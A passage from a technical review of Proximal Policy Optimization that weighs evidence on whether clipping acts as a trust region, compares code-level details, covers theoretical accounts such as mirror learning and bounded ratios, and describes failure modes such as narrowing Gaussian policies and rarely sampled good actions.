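Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) judged clipping more favourably in *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*. They implemented more than 50 design choices in one program and trained over 250,000 agents on five simulated robots. To compare objectives, they drew 2,000 random configurations per task, each with one of six objectives, a learning rate between 0.00003 and 0.003, and 1, 3 or 10 epochs. They scored each objective by the 95th percentile of its results, roughly the best an engineer could expect from 20 random attempts at tuning.

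PPO's clipped objective came first on four of the five tasks and near the top on HalfCheetah. When each objective used its own best settings, PPO still led on Ant and Humanoid, the two hardest tasks, and was among the best on the other three. The plain policy gradient and V-trace, an objective designed for slightly outdated data, did worse than the rest on every task.

None of the six was the unclipped surrogate that Engstrom and colleagues tested, but V-trace comes close. The unclipped surrogate gives each sample a weight of $rA$ on ∇log π, and V-trace gives it

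$$\min(r,\ c)\,A,$$

where the study drew c from values between 1 and 2. The two are identical until the ratio reaches c. Past that point, V-trace holds the weight of a good action constant, so the sample keeps pushing, whereas PPO would have cut it off. The poor results of V-trace, in a search that included small learning rates and single epochs, are the best evidence that clipping does something a lower learning rate cannot fully replace.

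Two features of the study weaken that evidence. It scored each algorithm by its average reward throughout training, which penalises one that learns steadily but slowly, as an algorithm with a small learning rate would. It also kept all other choices close to PPO's defaults, including code-level settings that engineers had developed around the clipped objective. One default differed from normal practice, however. The program ran 256 copies of each task and collected 2,048 steps per iteration, so every rollout was only eight steps long. Andrychowicz and colleagues found elsewhere in the study that using many copies sharply reduced performance on some tasks.

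They attribute the ranking to trust regions, arguing that every objective except the bottom two keeps the new policy near the old one. This explanation fits PPO and some of the alternatives, but it fits less closely for another objective in the better group, which simply raises the log-probability of every action with a positive advantage.

### Tests since 2025

Recent experiments mostly follow the 2017 design, which removes clipping without changing the other settings, and they mostly get the same result. *A Simple and Effective Reinforcement Learning Method for Text-to-Image Diffusion Fine-tuning* (2025) trained image generators with and without clipping, on prompts that tested colour, shape and texture. On all three, the unclipped runs improved at first, then became less stable and finished with lower rewards, and the gap widened in later epochs. This extends the 2017 finding to much larger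 networks, but because the learning rate was not changed for the unclipped runs, the experiment cannot show that clipping was the only way to prevent the instability.

*Reparameterization Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) tested a related algorithm that discards samples with large ratios. Without this step, the algorithm performed much worse on a task in which a robot hand turns an object. Limiting it to one epoch per batch slowed learning and lowered the final score. Andrychowicz and colleagues also found that several passes over the data were crucial for learning from few samples. Clipping can act only after the first gradient step on a batch, so any benefit it has comes from making data reuse safer. Some of the performance gain that people credit to clipping may therefore come from the reuse itself.

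Recent evidence also suggests that the choice of restraint matters. In Colletti and Holzinger's tests, the KL penalty performed worse than clipping on both Humanoid and Ant. They attribute this to the penalty's single coefficient β, since a value large enough to hold back a few extreme samples also holds back the many that need no correction. Clipping instead treats each sample separately. The explanation is plausible, but separate treatment is not always necessary, since Sun and colleagues succeeded with early stopping, which also applies one rule to a whole batch.

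*Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* cites Engstrom and colleagues as showing that implementation details matter more than clipping. Their results on three robots support this. Removing the implementation optimisations from PPO lowered reward by 557 on Walker2d, 371 on Hopper and 132 on Humanoid. Removing clipping and retuning lowered it by 425 on Walker2d and 142 on Hopper, and did not lower it on Humanoid. However, the two losses on Walker2d are similar in size, and none of these results comes from a language model.

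### How well do the other parts do their jobs?

According to PPO's theory, a batch gives a fair estimate of the gradient, the critic makes that estimate less noisy, and raising the surrogate raises the reward. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues tested these three claims for PPO and TRPO in *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (2018) and found weak support for each.

Researchers approximated the true gradient with ten million samples and compared it with gradients from ordinary batches of about 2,000, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The gradients from ordinary batches were only weakly aligned with the true gradient, and the similarity was sometimes zero or negative. The estimates got worse as training went on and were worse on Humanoid than on simpler robots. The policies still kept improving, perhaps because a weak signal is enough.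 With 10,000 parameters, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.01 in magnitude, so even 0.1 would be well above chance, and the noise partly cancels over hundreds of updates.

The critic's predictions were about 50% off the true returns on Walker2d, even though it fitted its training targets well, because those targets are partly made of its own earlier predictions. Yet policies trained with this inaccurate critic earned almost ten times as much reward as policies trained without any such baseline. No experiment with clipping on these robots shows an effect nearly as large after retuning. The critic's large effect helps explain how reward scaling, which mostly helps the critic, could matter more than the objective PPO is known for.

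The surrogate tracked the true reward early in training, but later, steps that raised the surrogate often lowered the reward. Estimating both with far more samples largely fixed this for TRPO but not for PPO, whose steps still led consistently towards lower reward. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that the surrogate may be a poor guide even when measured accurately. This is evidence against the idea that PPO works because clipping keeps the policy where the surrogate is reliable. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of clipping, because PPO and TRPO also choose their steps in different ways.

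### Do the findings about code-level optimisations hold up?

PPO implementations contain more than the nine additions. The guide on the ICLR Blog Track counts 37 details that a programmer must match to reproduce OpenAI's results: 13 general ones, 9 for Atari, 9 for continuous control, 5 for networks with memory and 1 for actions made up of several discrete choices. The guide describes how the program works but does not measure how much each detail contributes to performance. Some details are clearly important. In the guide's informal tests, leaving pixel values between 0 and 255 instead of dividing them by 255 made the KL divergence explode at the first update. Others look accidental, such as a rule that presses "fire" at the start of some games, which nobody at OpenAI or DeepMind could trace to a source.

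Implementation details can change a result more than the choice of algorithm does. On the Atari game Breakout, OpenAI's own PPO code scored about 275 in its 2017 version, 114 in a 2018 revision and 409 in its January 2020 version. *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* (2025) compared several PPO programs on the same set of games and found that even the high-performing ones differed significantly on nine games.

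How much an addition helps also depends on how well the rest of the program is tuned. Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, measured this dependence directly. They define an algorithm's sensitivity as

$$\text{average score, tuned for each task} \;-\; \text{average score of the best single setting}.$$

Adkins and colleagues measured how sensitive PPO and six variants are to their settings, meaning how much the average score falls when one setting is used for every task instead of tuning for each. For example, if one setting scores 0.9 on task X and 0.3 on task Y, and another scores 0.4 and 0.8, tuning for each task averages 0.85 and using either setting for both averages 0.6, so the sensitivity is 0.25. They tested each method on five simulated robots with 625 combinations of the two learning rates, the entropy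 bonus and λ, running each combination 200 times on each robot, for a total of over 4.3 million runs. Every method of normalising advantages raised both the score with per-task tuning and the sensitivity. The usual method, minibatch normalisation, raised the score by more than it raised sensitivity.

Put side by side, the three studies agree on less than one would hope.

| Component | Engstrom and colleagues | Andrychowicz and colleagues | Adkins and colleagues |
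|---|---|---|---|
| Value clipping | No benefit | Harmful at every threshold | Not tested |
| Initialisation | Needed for top reward | Small weights in the last policy layer: +66% on Humanoid | Not tested |
| Learning-rate annealing | Needed for top reward | Small gains, but +15% on Ant | Not tested |
| Scaling for the critic | Reward scaling needed for top reward | Value normalisation crucial on two tasks, harmful on Walker2d | Compressing large value targets lowered the score |
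| Observation normalisation | Not tested separately | Crucial on four of five tasks | Little effect |
| Advantage normalisation | Not tested separately | Little effect | Higher tuned score, more sensitivity |

Only value clipping has consistently unfavourable results, and initialisation has solid support from two studies. Several of the conflicts between studies probably arise because these choices interact. Andrychowicz and colleagues suspected that value normalisation hurt performance on Walker2d because they had switched off value clipping for that test. Adkins and colleagues searched learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.1 when testing observation normalisation, and a well-chosen rate may make up for badly scaled inputs.

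Engstrom and colleagues claim that much of PPO's performance comes from additions outside its objective. This general claim is better supported than any ranking of the individual additions.

Adkins and colleagues did not vary clipping, but their measure suggests a way to reconcile the evidence. Clipping may add little to PPO's best possible score while making good scores much easier to find. Removing it was disastrous in 2017 and harmful in image generation when the other settings were held fixed, but lowered scores by between 0 and 13% after a search over settings. An algorithm that tolerates a learning rate five times too high is useful to an engineer who can't run a search for every new robot, even if another algorithm could match its reward with more tuning. A fair test would give clipped and unclipped PPO the same search over learning rates, epochs and code-level settings, and compare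 both their tuned scores and their sensitivity. For now, the evidence that clipping makes PPO easier to tune is stronger than the evidence that it improves PPO's best policies.

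## If clipping is not a trust region, why are most runs stable?

PPO's ratios often leave the clip range, and its updates are many times larger than those for which TRPO's theorem guarantees improvement, yet runs on familiar tasks usually keep improving. Suitable learning rates and other code-level choices account for part of this. Researchers have also proposed four explanations based on the objective itself. In two of them, the clipped objective's target is a policy that is certain to be better than the old one. In the third, PPO is stable because it limits how fast the policy changes, and in the fourth, because it learns more cautiously from good results than from bad ones.

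### Mirror learning

Kuba, Schroeder de Witt and Foerster (2022), in *Mirror Learning*, gave PPO-Clip a guarantee that does not depend on how far the policy moves. They rewrote the clipped objective as the plain surrogate minus a penalty, the "drift":

$$\min\big(rA,\ \text{clip}(r,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)A\big) = rA - \underbrace{\max\big(0,\ (r-\text{clip}(r,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon))\,A\big)}_{\text{drift}}$$

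The drift is the part of the surrogate that clipping removes. It is never negative, and it is zero as long as the ratio stays within the clipping range.

The proof of improvement looks at one state at a time. Let $L(s)$ be the clipped objective in state $s$, averaged over the old policy's actions, and $D(s)$ the average drift. The average of $rA$ over those actions is the new policy's expected advantage, so

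$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[A(s,a)\big] = L(s) + D(s).$$

The old policy has $L(s) = 0$ because exact advantages average to zero. A policy that maximises the clipped objective separately in every state therefore has $L(s) \ge 0$ everywhere. Since $D(s)$ is never negative, its expected advantage is at least zero everywhere. By the performance difference identity, the policy earns at least as much as the old one, whichever states it visits.

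TRPO's bound subtracts a penalty for distance from the old policy because the new policy may spend its time in states where it does badly. There are no such states in this argument. In the earlier two-action example, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the clipped objective is equally high when the rare action's probability is 0.28 and when it is 1, but the expected advantage rises from 1.8 to 9. Both policies improve on the old one, and the one that moved further is better.

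PPO maximises an average over states, so Kuba and colleagues also had to show that the policy with the best average leaves no state worse off. If $L(s)$ were negative in one state, restoring the old policy's behaviour only in that state would raise the average, so the policy could not have been the maximiser.

A neural network usually cannot make that repair, because the same parameters determine its behaviour in every state. Suppose the old policy enters a left-hand room 99% of the time and a right-hand room 1% of the time, and both rooms have the same value under that policy. An update makes the policy always go right. It also raises the clipped objective by 0.1 in the left room and lowers it by 2 in the right room, where the new policy's expected advantage is also −2. The clipped objective is weighted by the old policy's visits, so it rises by 0.99 × 0.1 − 0.01 × 2, or 0.079. The return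 falls by 2, because the new policy always enters the right room.

Sampling error also breaks the argument, because the proof that large policy changes are harmless relies on exact advantages. *Discovered Policy Optimisation* (2022), a follow-up to mirror learning, describes how programs instead approximate the objective with sample averages and maximise it by gradient ascent on a network. If sampling error gives a bad action a positive advantage estimate, the estimated objective no longer penalises a large move towards that action.

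Kuba and colleagues also prove convergence to the highest possible return, but their proof has a gap for PPO-Clip. The objective is flat once a bad action's ratio falls below 0.8, so a maximiser may set that action's probability to zero. The clipped objective has no term for actions the old policy never takes, so it cannot restore the action, even if changes elsewhere later make it the best choice.

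The theorem is also too general to explain PPO's stability. It allows a drift of zero, which turns the method into policy iteration, a classical algorithm that switches to the best action in every state. So the theorem cannot explain why PPO failed in 2017 when Schulman and colleagues removed clipping. Kuba and colleagues ran experiments on three toy problems, the largest a grid of 25 squares, with one run per setting. They tried KL divergence, two squared distances and no drift, but not PPO's drift. All versions improved steadily, and the choice of drift made little difference.

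Kuba and colleagues draw one distinction that can be tested against real results. They argue that PPO-KL did poorly because its changing penalty coefficient is discontinuous and so falls outside the theory, which does cover a fixed coefficient. But adaptive and fixed penalties scored about the same in the 2017 benchmark, which does not support this explanation.

### A true limit on the ratio

*Bounded Ratio Reinforcement Learning* maximises the surrogate under the constraint that clipping resembles, which keeps the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε for every action in every state. Because the probabilities must still add up to 1, the amount added to some actions has to equal the amount removed from others. The optimum therefore divides the actions at the median of $Q$, so that the old policy is equally likely to choose an action from either half, and moves the upper half to the upper limit and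 the lower half to the lower limit. If the probabilities did not have to add up to 1, the optimum would instead raise every action with a positive advantage and lower the rest.

The table shows four equally likely actions with ε = 0.2. Their average value is 3 and their median is 1.5.

| Q | Advantage | PPO's target ratio | Best ratio within the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 1 | −2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
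| 2 | −1 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 9 | 6 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

PPO's target for each sample is the ratio at which it stops contributing to the gradient. No policy can match all four targets, because the probabilities would add up to 0.9 instead of 1. A policy fully satisfies the clipped objective only if it raises the best action's ratio to at least 1.6. Under the true constraint, that ratio stops at 1.2, and the remaining probability goes to the third action even though it is worse than average.

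The constrained optimum always improves on the old policy. With $m(s)$ for the median, its gain is

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\text{old}}) = \frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi^*},\,a\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\big[\,|Q(s,a) - m(s)|\,\big],$$

which cannot be negative. The reason is the same as in mirror learning: the expected advantage is at least zero in every state. The limit on the ratios is not what makes the policy better. In the table's example, the constrained optimum has an expected advantage of 0.5, and the policy that gives the best action a ratio of 1.6 has one of 1.2.

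The median formula needs a threshold that splits the old policy's probability exactly in half, which is often impossible with a few discrete actions. If one action has a probability of 1/4 and the other 3/4, no threshold works. The paper therefore adds a smoothing term of strength λ, and the optimal ratio becomes

$$r^* = 1 + \epsilon\tanh\!\Big(\frac{Q(s,a)-\mu(s)}{2\lambda}\Big),$$

where μ(s) is a softened median that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the example with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, a very small λ gives ratios of about 0.98 for the common action and 1.2 for the rare one.

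The paper also gives a guarantee for a network that only approximates this optimum. The guarantee subtracts several penalties from the ideal gain. At γ = 0.99, one of these penalties alone can cancel the whole gain unless the network's total variation distance from the ideal policy is below about 0.005 in every state. TRPO's theorem has the same number, but here the distance is measured from the ideal policy. With ε = 0.2, the old policy can be 0.1 away from the ideal one, so the network would have to cover about 95% of that distance in such a state, and ordinary PPO updates fall far short of this.

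The resulting algorithm, Bounded Policy Optimization (BPO), penalises each ratio for being above or below its target, whereas PPO stops pushing the ratio once it reaches the target. BPO matched or beat PPO on most tasks, using ten seeds for each control and Atari task.

| Task | BPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 4,871 | 4,230 |
| Humanoid | 1,570 | 781 |
| Hopper | 3,505 | 2,498 |
| Swimmer | 355 | 362 |
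| Breakout | 375 | 360 |
| Asterix | 11,248 | 9,472 |

The comparison is confounded because the two algorithms had different settings. On Ant, BPO used a clip range of 0.3 and a learning rate about five times PPO's, and collected four times as much data per iteration. Hopper is the fairest test because the listed settings differ only in the λ of the advantage estimates. BPO's lead there is large. BPO also did much better than PPO on rough ground with 4,096 parallel simulations of the G1 humanoid robot, but it used twice as many epochs.

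The experiments support pulling ratios back towards their targets more strongly than they support the theory behind it. On the G1, replacing the median with the ordinary average made no clear difference. With the average and little smoothing, BPO is nearly the same as the rollback objective that Wang and colleagues proposed in 2019, with that objective's reversed slope at full strength. For PPO, the bounded-ratio account explains why the gradient initially points in a sensible direction and why it makes sense for a sample to stop contributing to the gradient. It doesn't explain why training stays stable after ratios have passed their targets.

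### Staying near a recent policy

Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman (2021), in *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization*, argue that the old policy has two separate jobs in PPO. It corrects for the fact that another policy chose the sampled actions, and for this job it must be the policy that collected the data. It is also the reference point for limiting the update, and for this job any recent policy will do. They call this reference the proximal policy, $\pi_{\text{prox}}$, and separate the two jobs in the objective:

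$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{old}}}\Big[\frac{\pi_{\text{prox}}}{\pi_{\text{old}}}\,\min\big(r_{\text{prox}}A,\ \text{clip}(r_{\text{prox}},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)\Big], \qquad r_{\text{prox}} = \frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{prox}}}$$

Suppose the data-collecting policy gave a good action a probability of 0.10, and training has since raised it to 0.15. In ordinary PPO, the ratio is already 1.5, so the sample has no effect. If the proximal policy is the recent policy instead, the sample can still raise the probability to 0.18.

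Hilton and colleagues tested the two jobs, correcting for old data and keeping the policy close to an earlier one, by training PPO on 16 video games and storing each batch for a fixed number of iterations before using it. When the recent policy did both jobs, even slightly old data made training very unstable because the correction was wrong. When the policy that collected the data did both, training was more stable but slower, because the objective kept the policy close to a version it had long since improved on. When each job had its own policy, performance hardly fell until the data was about eight iterations old, or more than 500,000 game steps.

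They conclude that the speed at which the policy changes matters, not its distance from the policy that collected the data. They suggest viewing PPO as a natural policy gradient method, which seeks the most improvement for a given amount of change in the policy. This would explain why lowering the learning rate can have much of the same effect as clipping. It also fits Sun and colleagues' success with an unclipped objective and early stopping.

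Hilton and colleagues used the same idea to predict how batch size affects PPO. When each iteration collects less data, PPO replaces its old policy more often, so this reference point is more recent and constrains the new policy less. They kept the reference point's age constant by using a moving average of past network weights. They also lowered the learning rate and adjusted the advantage normalisation. With these changes, the final normalised score differed by only 0.052 between training with 256 parallel games and training with one.

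This experiment, which used phasic policy gradient, a relative of PPO, with a KL penalty instead of clipping, also suggests that the reference point matters less than the learning rate. At the smallest batch size, leaving out the learning-rate adjustment widened the gap by 0.709, while leaving out the moving-average adjustment widened it by 0.041. Hilton and colleagues attribute the smaller effect to the algorithm's low sensitivity to changes in the KL penalty. In a separate test on one game, halving the reference point's age weakened the restraint about as much as halving the penalty coefficient, at least over a moderate range, which supports their reasoning about age.

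In the same experiments, staying near the data-collecting policy did help once the data was old enough, which is an exception to Hilton and colleagues' account. They also acknowledge a conflict with the 2015 TRPO results, which favoured a limit measured from the data-collecting policy. They suspect that such constraints were simply easier to tune at the time.

Language models are a harder test because a fast inference program often generates the answers while a separate training program computes the gradients, and the two assign slightly different probabilities even with identical parameters. Qi and colleagues trained a small model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already sometimes solve. Their method was stable when it limited updates relative to the inference program's probabilities. When they changed only the reference, using probabilities recomputed by the training program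 instead, the mismatch between the two programs grew and performance collapsed.

This result contradicts the claim that any recent policy will do, but the two policies here differ because two programs compute them, whereas in the video games they differed in age. A recomputed reference point is reset at every iteration, so it may never limit the growing gap between the programs. *Missing Old Logits in Asynchronous Agentic RL* (2026) explains that the single ratio in ordinary PPO mixes the effects of age and mismatch. Separating them requires the training program's own probabilities for the old policy, which the program may not have saved.

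Separating the jobs does not always help with old data either. *AsyncOPD* (2026) tested the method in distillation, where a student model learns from a teacher's assessment of the student's answers. The separated version of PPO did not consistently beat a simpler objective without clipping, and its accuracy was low.

### Pessimism and exploration

In *Clipped-Objective Policy Gradients for Pessimistic Policy Optimization*, Markowitz and Staley (2023) start from the fact that the clipped objective limits gains but not losses. They argue that this pessimism stops a policy from settling too early on the first action that seems to work. The policy then keeps exploring, so its action probabilities should be more spread out (higher entropy).

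COPG is a more pessimistic version of PPO, designed to test the idea. It replaces the ratio in the objective with the action's log probability and clips it at the same points. A sample that still contributes to the gradient weights ∇log π by $A$, whereas in PPO the weight is $rA$.

| A | r | Weight in PPO | Weight in COPG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1 |
| −1 | 0.9 | −0.9 | −1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
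| −1 | 10 | −10 | −1 |

In the first two rows, the policy has moved in the direction the advantage favours. COPG then takes smaller steps than PPO towards good actions and larger steps away from bad ones, as Markowitz and Staley intended. In the last two rows, the policy has moved the wrong way, and COPG takes larger steps than PPO towards good actions and smaller steps away from bad ones. It never gives a bad action the huge weight that PPO can.

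COPG got more reward than PPO on standard simulated robots, on navigation tasks with obstacles, and on a robot arm learning ten tasks at once. Its policy entropy was also generally higher. All settings came from earlier work with PPO, so tuning is unlikely to explain COPG's lead. The tests used only continuous actions, with five seeds per single-task agent and three for the robot arm.

These results show that changing PPO's objective can improve both exploration and reward, but they don't show that pessimism makes PPO stable. Showing that would require comparing PPO with a less pessimistic version. Based on the last row of the table, COPG's new objective may instead have helped by removing extreme weights.

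Research on language models, however, suggests that one of PPO's two clipping limits makes the policy explore less. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) isolates the effect of clipping by analysing training with random rewards, where the advantages carry no information. The lower limit raises entropy, while the upper limit, the half of PPO's pessimism that caps good actions, reduces it.

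The upper limit has this effect because it mainly restrains rare actions. If the limit is a ratio of 1.2, an action with a probability of 0.9 can never reach it, since its probability cannot exceed 1, but a rare action reaches it after a tiny increase in probability. In *Learning on the Job* (2025), a symmetric clip range of 0.2 steadily lowered entropy and led to poor test results. Raising only the upper limit to 0.28 made entropy rise and greatly improved accuracy.

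Qi and colleagues' experiments are also evidence against reacting strongly to bad actions. They began with an unstable, unclipped method and blocked updates only for penalised tokens whose probability had already fallen by at least 0.5. This stabilised training, although the blocked updates made up no more than 0.5% of the total. Large updates away from bad actions may help a robot explore, but a few excessive ones can destabilise a language model's training.

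### An experiment that could separate the accounts

The four accounts are partly compatible. Mirror learning and the bounded-ratio theory both rely on the condition that no state's expected advantage is negative, but they differ in whether they limit the ratios. Hilton and colleagues' account covers noisy advantages and imperfect networks, which the exact theorems leave out. Pessimism could affect exploration over a whole run without determining whether any single update succeeds. The remaining disagreement is over whether the shape of the objective matters once the policy's rate of change is controlled.

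Most existing comparisons cannot settle this, because changing the objective also changes how fast the policy moves. A better experiment would compare ordinary clipping, clipping with a pull back to the target, a KL penalty, COPG, and clipping without the outer minimum. Researchers would adjust each version's learning rate so that all versions had the same average KL divergence per environment step. They would repeat the runs with reference policies of different ages. In a simulator, they could also restart from many states and estimate how often an update made the expected advantage negative.

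| Account | Expected result at equal speed |
|---|---|
| Mirror learning | Larger batches and more flexible networks leave fewer states worse off, however far the policy moves |
| Bounded ratio | Pulling ratios back to their targets beats ordinary clipping |
| Limited speed | All versions are about equally stable, and the reference policy need not be the one that collected the data |
| Pessimism | Removing the outer minimum reduces entropy and final reward |

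Evidence from control tasks fits the limited-speed account best, because changes to the learning rate and stopping rule have had large effects. Mirror learning fits the evidence less well. Deeper networks should come closer to its ideal, in which the policy can be chosen freely in every state, but in Xie and colleagues' tests they made PPO's ratios explode. BPO's lead over PPO on Hopper suggests that the shape of the objective matters too, though nobody has compared the two algorithms at the same speed.

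Such an experiment would need to check that clipping takes effect. In *Probe the Harness*, Pan (2026) trained a language model on old data and compared several methods. One was meant to be clipped PPO, but the program recomputed the old policy's probabilities just before the single gradient step on each batch, so every ratio was 1 and nothing was clipped. With answers from a model up to 96 updates old, accuracy ended between 10% and 28%. Adding a correction for the model that had written the answers raised accuracy to between 76% and 79%, although clipping was still inactive.

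The result supports Hilton and colleagues' point that the correction must use the data-collecting policy, but it is not evidence about the restraint on updates. Pan also found a storage error in a second program that made it train on its first batch 33 times in a row. The corrected method's reward fell to zero with the error and reached 0.70 without it. Comparing reference policies of different ages would require the same kind of storage, so researchers would have to record which batch each update used as well as its age.

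## When and why does PPO fail?

PPO fails in control tasks and games in several ways, and clipping causes only some of them. Clipping slows the discovery of good actions that the policy rarely takes, and it cannot undo a step that has already gone too far. It also doesn't prevent other failures that it does not cause, such as a network's gradual loss of its ability to learn, which also affect algorithms without clipping.

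### A policy that jumps away from the reward

*Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization*, by Hsu, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, presents three small constructed problems on which standard PPO fails. In each, the learner takes one action, receives a reward and starts again.

In one problem, the action is a single number. The reward peaks when the action is about −0.9 and is pure noise outside the interval from −1.0 to −0.8. A Gaussian policy quickly moved to the peak and narrowed around it. After about ten iterations, it drifted away and the reward dropped.

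The trouble comes from how a narrow Gaussian policy reacts to actions in its tails. If the policy has mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\mu}\log\pi(a) = \frac{a-\mu}{\sigma^2}.$$

Suppose μ is −0.9 and σ is 0.05, and the program takes a plain gradient step, with a step size of 0.01, on a single action of −0.8 whose advantage is 1. The mean moves by 0.01 × 0.1/0.0025 = 0.4, or eight standard deviations, to −0.5. Early in training, when σ was 1, an action also two standard deviations from the mean would have moved it by only 0.02.

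Clipping cannot prevent this jump, because the jump is the first step on the batch, and it does little to reverse it. The new policy gives the action −0.8 about a ten-millionth of its old density. The sample's contribution to the gradient shrinks in proportion, so the next step would move the mean back by only about 0.0000001. In the next batch, each action has roughly a one-in-a-billion chance of landing at −0.8 or below, so the policy receives only noise.

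A KL penalty pulls the policy back harder the further it has moved. In this example, a penalty with β = 0.25 would bring the mean back to −0.9 in one step, though a much larger β would overshoot. Hsu and colleagues found that a KL penalty made PPO more robust on this problem, as did replacing the Gaussian with a Beta distribution. The Beta distribution covers a bounded interval and weights the sampled actions more evenly. It also doubled PPO's reward on Humanoid after a million steps.

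The failure is hard to see on standard benchmarks, partly because their designers set sensible limits on the actions and the reward usually changes smoothly with the action. Many PPO implementations also use the same standard deviation in every state, which keeps it from shrinking quickly.

Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, connect the shrinking standard deviation σ to loss of plasticity, a trained network's reduced ability to learn new things. They prove lower bounds on the typical gradient and on the sharpest curvature of the objective, which grow like 1/σ and 1/σ² respectively. Plain gradient descent becomes unstable when the step size exceeds 2 divided by that curvature, so halving σ would cut the largest safe step to a quarter. The bounds contain constants that depend on the policy, and the gradient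 and curvature are guaranteed to diverge only if these constants do not vanish as σ shrinks.

In their experiments, the standard deviation σ affected how much plasticity PPO lost, and they argue that several known remedies work by changing σ indirectly. Optimisers such as Adam, which rescale each step by the size of recent gradients, prevent the worst jumps as long as σ shrinks smoothly. The 1/σ² factor comes from the Gaussian density and would be present even without clipping. Clipping contributes to the problem because it provides no way to recover from a bad step.

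### Good actions that the policy rarely takes

Hsu and colleagues also tested PPO on a problem with 100 discrete actions. Half give no reward, one gives an average reward of 1, and the rest give about 0.5. PPO with clipping settled on one of these middling actions in about half of the runs.

If every action starts with a probability of 0.01, a batch of 64 samples misses the best one 53% of the time. The middling actions then look like the best available, and the clipped objective rewards raising their probabilities by up to 20%, with some of that probability taken from the best action. After a few such batches, the policy samples the best action even less often. Cutting the learning rate by a factor of 100 still left 15% of runs stuck, while PPO with a KL penalty from the new policy to the old one succeeded in all 20 runs.

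The difference probably arises because clipping ignores the size of an advantage once a sample reaches the clipping limit. Even when the batch contains the best action, the incentive to raise its probability ends at a ratio of 1.2, as it does for a middling action. Under a KL penalty, the ideal ratio grows exponentially with the advantage. With β = 1, the reward gap of 0.5 would give the best action a ratio about 1.65 times that of a middling action. But the penalty cannot help with actions that never appear in the data. With 1,000 actions, it found the best one in about 30% of runs, compared with less than 10% for clipping.

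*Trust Region-Guided Proximal Policy Optimization* proves a theorem about this kind of trap for a simplified PPO. The algorithm samples one action at a time, multiplies its probability by 1.2 if the reward is positive or 0.8 if it is negative, and shares the difference equally among the other actions. The theorem shows that if the best action starts out much less likely than the other rewarding ones, its expected probability keeps falling.

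In the worked example, three actions earn 1, 0.5 and −50, and the policy starts with probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2.

| Sampled action | Chance | Best action's new probability |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.2 | 0.24 |
| Second-best | 0.6 | 0.14 |
| Worst | 0.2 | 0.22 |

The probability-weighted average of the last column is 0.176, so the best action becomes less likely on average even though its reward is twice its rival's. According to the paper, its expected probability is only about 0.001 after six steps.

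The first step is sound, but the later ones are less reliable because the simplified rule allows negative probabilities. Sampling the second-best action three times in a row, which happens 37% of the time, would give the best action a probability of −0.018. The rule also uses raw rewards where PPO uses advantages. With an exact critic, PPO would start to lower the second-best action's probability once the worst action was about a hundred times rarer than the best, because the second-best action's advantage would then be negative.

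The experiments support a milder version of the claim. PPO got stuck in three of ten runs on the three-action problem and in two of ten on a similar problem with continuous actions. A plain policy gradient found the best action on both, so clipping is a plausible cause, although the sample is small. Beta policies did no better than Gaussian ones on the continuous problem, which limits how far Hsu and colleagues' remedy generalises.

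Even when nothing goes wrong, a fixed clip range makes PPO slow to learn to favour actions that start out unlikely. If an action's probability rises by 20% per iteration, it takes 22 iterations to go from 0.01 to 0.5, and 47 to get there from 0.0001. These totals count only iterations in which the policy samples the action. *BandPO* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) describes the same limit for language models, where a token with a probability of 0.08 can gain only 0.016 before clipping takes effect.

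Trust region-guided PPO (TRGPPO) widens the clip range for unlikely actions. It sets each action's limits to the smallest and largest ratios that any policy could give it while staying within a KL divergence of δ in that state. For an action with old probability $p$, the limits are the two solutions $X$ of

$$(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-pX} - p\ln X = \delta.$$

At δ = 0.0204, an action with a probability of 0.5 has the usual upper limit of 1.2 on its probability ratio. For an action with a probability of 0.01, the limit is about 4.5, so its probability can rise to 0.045 in one iteration instead of 0.012.

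TRGPPO achieved higher reward than PPO on five of six simulated robots. Its policies were also more spread out over actions, and the two methods had similar KL divergences. On Walker2d, TRGPPO reached a reward of 3,000 in 269,000 steps, while PPO took 454,000.

In tests by Wang and colleagues, methods that restrain the policy more tightly also improved on PPO, so these scores do not show that slow discovery limited PPO's performance. The small problems are better evidence for the mechanism, but we can infer little from them about how often it matters on a real robot.

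### A poor starting point

The remaining problem from Hsu and colleagues has two reward peaks, a lower one at an action of +1 and a higher one at −2. The Gaussian policy starts with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so it samples actions near +1 about 4.5 times as often as actions near −2. The lower peak produces smaller gradients but many more of them, and the policy settles there.

This failure can occur without clipping, because clipping cannot affect the first gradient, which already points the wrong way. A Beta policy that started almost uniform over the permitted actions found the higher peak. But Hsu and colleagues expect Beta policies to fail too if the best region is very narrow and a fairly good one is very wide.

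### When the network stops telling states apart

Long training can also damage the policy network. Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024), in *No Representation, No Trust*, tracked the rank of the network's features, which are the outputs of its last hidden layer. The rank is the number of independent directions needed to capture 99% of the features' variation across a batch of states. When the rank is very low, different states produce nearly the same features, so the policy can hardly treat them differently.

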